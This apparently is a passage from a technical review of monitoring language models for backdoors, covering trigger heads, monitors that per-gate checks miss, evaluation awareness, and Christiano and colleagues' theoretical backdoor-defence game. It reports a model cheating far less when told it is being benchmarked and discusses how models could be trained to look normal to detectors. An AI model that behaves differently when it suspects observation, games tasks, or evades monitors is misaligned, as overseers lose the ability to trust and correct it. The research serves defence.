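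Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether a trigger works through the attention heads that normally carry the output language. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, made of other Latin words of the same length. They then replaced one head's activations with that head's average after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French:

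$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced})-\log p(y\mid \text{fake trigger})$$

Here y is the first token of a French continuation. To find the heads that normally encode the language, they used text without the trigger and replaced a head's activations on English passages with its average on French ones. Each procedure gave a list of the ten heads with the largest effect. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one.

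In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French (an index of 0.33) and six for German (0.43). Across all three models, the lists shared three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43). Two unrelated lists would usually share none.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses for language, and that looking for unusual activations therefore "has a blind spot". But they didn't run a detector, and at least four of the ten trigger heads in each comparison were not on the list of language heads. The model also has to recognise the Latin words before it can switch language. Information about the trigger formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, whereas the three heads that stood out most for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30. A monitor on a late layer might therefore detect little more than that the model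 is writing French.

A monitor on an early layer is more likely to catch the trigger, but a rare Latin phrase may look unusual there whether or not it triggers anything. The fake triggers would be a good test of this, because a detector that flagged them as often as the real ones would be responding to rare Latin phrases in general.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest watching heads whose normal function is known. A rule could raise an alarm when the French heads are active although nothing in the prompt calls for French, a combination that is suspicious even though each condition is normal on its own. But someone would have to know in advance which behaviour to watch, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of the network in the same way.

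### What a monitor doesn't record

If two runs of a network leave the same record, a monitor can't tell them apart. On-off patterns leave out how active each neuron was, and a trace of an agent's actions leaves out why it took them. The fingerprint detector by Min and colleagues takes its measurements at the last token of the prompt, so it can't catch a departure that begins halfway through the answer.

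Monitoring more layers produces more false alarms. If each of 32 layers had its own monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, and the false alarms were independent, 27.5% of normal inputs would set off at least one monitor. To keep the total at 1%, each monitor would need a rate of about 0.03%, and thresholds that strict would miss more departures. In practice the layers are related, so the total would be lower than 27.5%, but it would still rise with every layer added.

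Even a monitor that records every part of a system can miss a departure if it checks the parts one at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example that Thomas Read found. In its smallest useful version, a function f takes four on/off inputs and outputs 1 if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. The backdoored version is

$$f^*(x)=((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3)\,x_3$$

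where ∨ means OR and two terms side by side mean AND. The two functions differ only on the input 1110, for which f outputs 0 and f* outputs 1. The table follows that input through the gates of f*.

| Gate | What it receives on 1110 | Share of all inputs that give it the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ AND $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 25% |
| $x_1$ OR the first gate | 1, 0 | 37.5% |
| second gate AND $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 37.5% |
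| $x_4$ AND $x_3$ | 0, 1 | 25% |
| third gate OR fourth gate | 1, 0 | 25% |
| fifth gate AND $x_3$ | 1, 1 | 31.25% |

Nothing unusual happens at any gate. The same construction works for any number of inputs. With 30 inputs, the trigger is one combination in about a billion, yet every gate still receives each of its possible patterns at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that stored each gate's familiar patterns separately would never raise an alarm.

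Storing the outputs of all the gates together as a single binary word would almost certainly expose the trigger. But with 30 inputs and a million random reference cases, about half of all normal inputs would also produce a word that hadn't been stored.

Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula first. The four-input version is equivalent to $x_1x_2x_3\vee x_4x_3$, and with 30 inputs the first term is 1 on only one input in 537 million. Checking that term alone would catch the trigger with hardly any false alarms. This is a good argument for readable features and extracted rules, because a better description can turn an unusual combination into a single unusual part. But the new description helps only if it computes exactly what the original does, and nobody knows how to find such a description for a large network.

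### Faults in the reference data

A monitor also treats faults in its reference data as usual reasoning. If the monitor stores patterns, a single example of a fault is enough for it to accept that fault later. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a reference set of 200 inputs has a 2% chance of containing an example. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 inputs and 99.8% with 60,000. Larger reference sets reduce false alarms, but they also make the monitor more likely to accept rare faults.

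One remedy is to store a pattern only if it occurs several times, much as Cho and colleagues drop transitions that occurred only once. If the engineer required 20 occurrences among the 60,000 inputs, the fault would almost certainly not be stored, because it would occur about six times. But harmless patterns that occur less than about once in 3,000 inputs would not be stored either, and they would raise false alarms later.

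Such a threshold doesn't help if the fault is common, as it was in the two models on which Min and colleagues' detector missed most attacks. If an earlier version of the model didn't have the fault, an engineer could take the reference data from that version, but any harmless change since then might also raise alarms. Alarms for known faults, such as GAVEL's, are useful here because they don't need a record of normal behaviour.

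### Models that recognise tests

Engineers could try to keep faults out of the reference data by collecting it only in controlled tests, where they can check every answer. That works less well if the model recognises the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

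A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own audits, which looked for a connection between this suspicion and the model's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

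*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides one small measurement of the effect on behaviour. In a task that offered a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds more widely, a reference set drawn from tests the model can recognise would contain far too few examples of what it does in ordinary use.

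If a model cheats only when it doesn't suspect a test, reference data collected during tests won't include the process behind the cheating, so in principle that process should raise an alarm. But ordinary use also differs from tests in many harmless ways, so the monitor might raise false alarms constantly. Collecting new reference data from ordinary use could reduce these, but that data would include the cheating, and the monitor might then treat it as normal.

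Engineers therefore need reference data from both sources. They can check how far the two differ by training a classifier to tell activations from one source apart from those of the other on prompts of the same kind. If the classifier succeeds, the test data alone are not a safe baseline. Engineers also need to refresh the data as users and tasks change. Reviewers should check new samples before adding them, and engineers should keep the old set for comparison, so that a fault can't become "usual" through many small updates.

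### Combining monitors

Keenan and colleagues point out that developers or attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal to a detector. They offer functional attribution partly as a second signal whose failures should be largely unrelated to those of latent-space detectors.

A second monitor helps only if it catches departures that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 30% of departures and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. Mahalanobis distance and feature counting would probably make a poor pair, since their results in Johnston and colleagues' experiments were almost identical. Pairing a monitor of activations with a monitor of each part's contribution would be a better choice. A second monitor can also raise the false alarm rate, since two monitors that each flag 1% of normal inputs could together flag up to 2%.

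Keenan and colleagues suggest letting a fast monitor decide which inputs go to a slow one, which would save a lot of computation. Functional attribution takes 26 seconds per input, so checking a million prompts a day would keep about 300 H100 processors busy. Min and colleagues' detector blocked 12.5% of clean prompts with Llama 3 8B. If a fast monitor passed on that share of all prompts, about 38 processors would be enough. The operator could also send the slow monitor a small random sample of the unflagged prompts. This wouldn't catch many of the departures that the fast monitor misses, but it would help the operator estimate how common they are.

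Developers should also keep the monitor out of training. If they penalise a model whenever the alarm goes off, training favours any change that stops the alarm. The model may lose the fault or keep it in a form that the monitor doesn't record. The alarm stops in both cases, so developers can no longer infer much from its silence. Choosing among versions of a model by how few alarms they raise has the same effect in a weaker form. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping at least one monitor out of both training and selection.

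### A game between attacker and defender

None of these measures comes with a guarantee. To find out when one is possible, Christiano and colleagues define a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
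4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of 50%, and has to tell which.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can win half the time by guessing. The trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f, because an attacker who already knew the trigger could put an exception there in f and move it elsewhere in f*. The defender then could not tell which function was the original.

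With unlimited computing time, the defender can use a disagreement alarm. The defender runs the function on random inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and checks whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. Several repetitions with fresh inputs then decide by majority vote. This works because the samples are small enough that most of them contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function usually doesn't learn the backdoor. If d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, the defender wins with a probability of at least

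$$1-15\,d\,\varepsilon$$

For d = 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 99.985%. No defender can do much better in general, because whatever the defender's strategy, some attacker can keep the probability at or below $1-\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, provided this bound is above one half.

TREPAN's trees are similar imitations, so the result gives some theoretical support to disagreement alarms. Leaving out rare exceptions is even an advantage here. But the result assumes that the defender can learn functions from the same class as the original and predict almost every normal answer. In the example, each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs, and the prediction would be wrong at most 0.005% of the time. Rules extracted from real networks often disagree with them on several per cent of normal inputs.

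### Why small decision trees can be defended

For small decision trees, the defender doesn't need to learn anything. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits and each question in the tree asks about one bit. A leaf that requires k different bits then receives a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. Christiano and colleagues' defender looks only at the leaf that the given input reaches, and rejects the input if

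$$2^{-k}\le\frac{\delta}{s}$$

where s is the maximum number of leaves and δ is the tolerated probability of a mistake.

A normal input rarely reaches such a deep leaf. There are at most s leaves, and each deep one receives at most δ/s of the inputs, so the deep leaves together receive at most δ of the inputs.

The trigger nearly always reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. Suppose it reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and at depth k* in the backdoored one. The two leaves give different answers, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both. Those inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, and the attacker may change the tree's answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so if the original leaf is shallow, the backdoored leaf must be deep. The proof works for any ε below δ²/s².

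With 100 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more. The guarantee covers backdoors that change fewer than one input in 100 million. If the trigger reached a leaf at depth 5 in the original tree, it must reach one at depth 22 or more in the backdoored tree, so the defender rejects it. The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no reference data.

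### From a tree to a network

This guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network that a tree only approximates. A small tree can single out a rare group of inputs only by adding tests, and the trigger has to pass through all of them. A network can hold the exception in its weights instead. The tree extracted from it would probably be the same as without the exception, because a sample of 100,000 inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including an exception that affects one in 100 million. The trigger would then reach an ordinary shallow leaf, and the depth check would accept it.

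The tree and the network might still give different answers on the trigger, since the tree would give the normal one. But the theorem doesn't limit how often their answers would also differ on normal inputs.

An exact tree would avoid the problem, but it could be enormous. A single layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible on-off patterns. For a tree with a trillion leaves and δ = 1%, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change fewer than about one input in $10^{28}$. The proof also assumes that the input bits are independent, but neighbouring pixels and words are closely related. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when the inputs are related, but they haven't proved it.

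### Why general circuits can't be defended efficiently

Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and with enough gates they can reproduce any computer calculation, including a neural network's. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can win the game for circuits in general. Their proof makes two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits. Obfuscating a circuit means rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour it came from.

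In the proof, f is a pseudorandom function. A secret key determines its answers, but they look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so learning from examples can't reveal the correct answer on x*. Inspecting the circuit doesn't help either. The proof uses an intermediate circuit that behaves exactly like f but stores its answer on x* separately, and obfuscation makes this circuit indistinguishable from f. The backdoored circuit differs from the intermediate one only in the stored answer, and without the full key both possible answers look equally likely. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

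The theorem rules out a method that works efficiently for every circuit, but not one that works for the networks people train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They don't know whether an efficient defence exists for formulas like the one in Read's example, which are more complex than small trees but simpler than general circuits.

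The game also differs from the researchers' main concern, a model that cooperates only while it detects signs of training. That fault would come from the training itself, not from an attacker who inserts it at a random place, so a second model trained in a similar way might acquire it too, and the two might not disagree. The researchers have more hope for checks on the mechanism, especially one that could detect how a model concludes that it is in training. Anthropic looks for something similar when it reads a model's test awareness, though only in audits.

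Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, which is access to the training data and the whole training process. That kind of information would be decisive in the proof, because a defender who had the original key could calculate the correct answer on x* and compare it with the circuit's.
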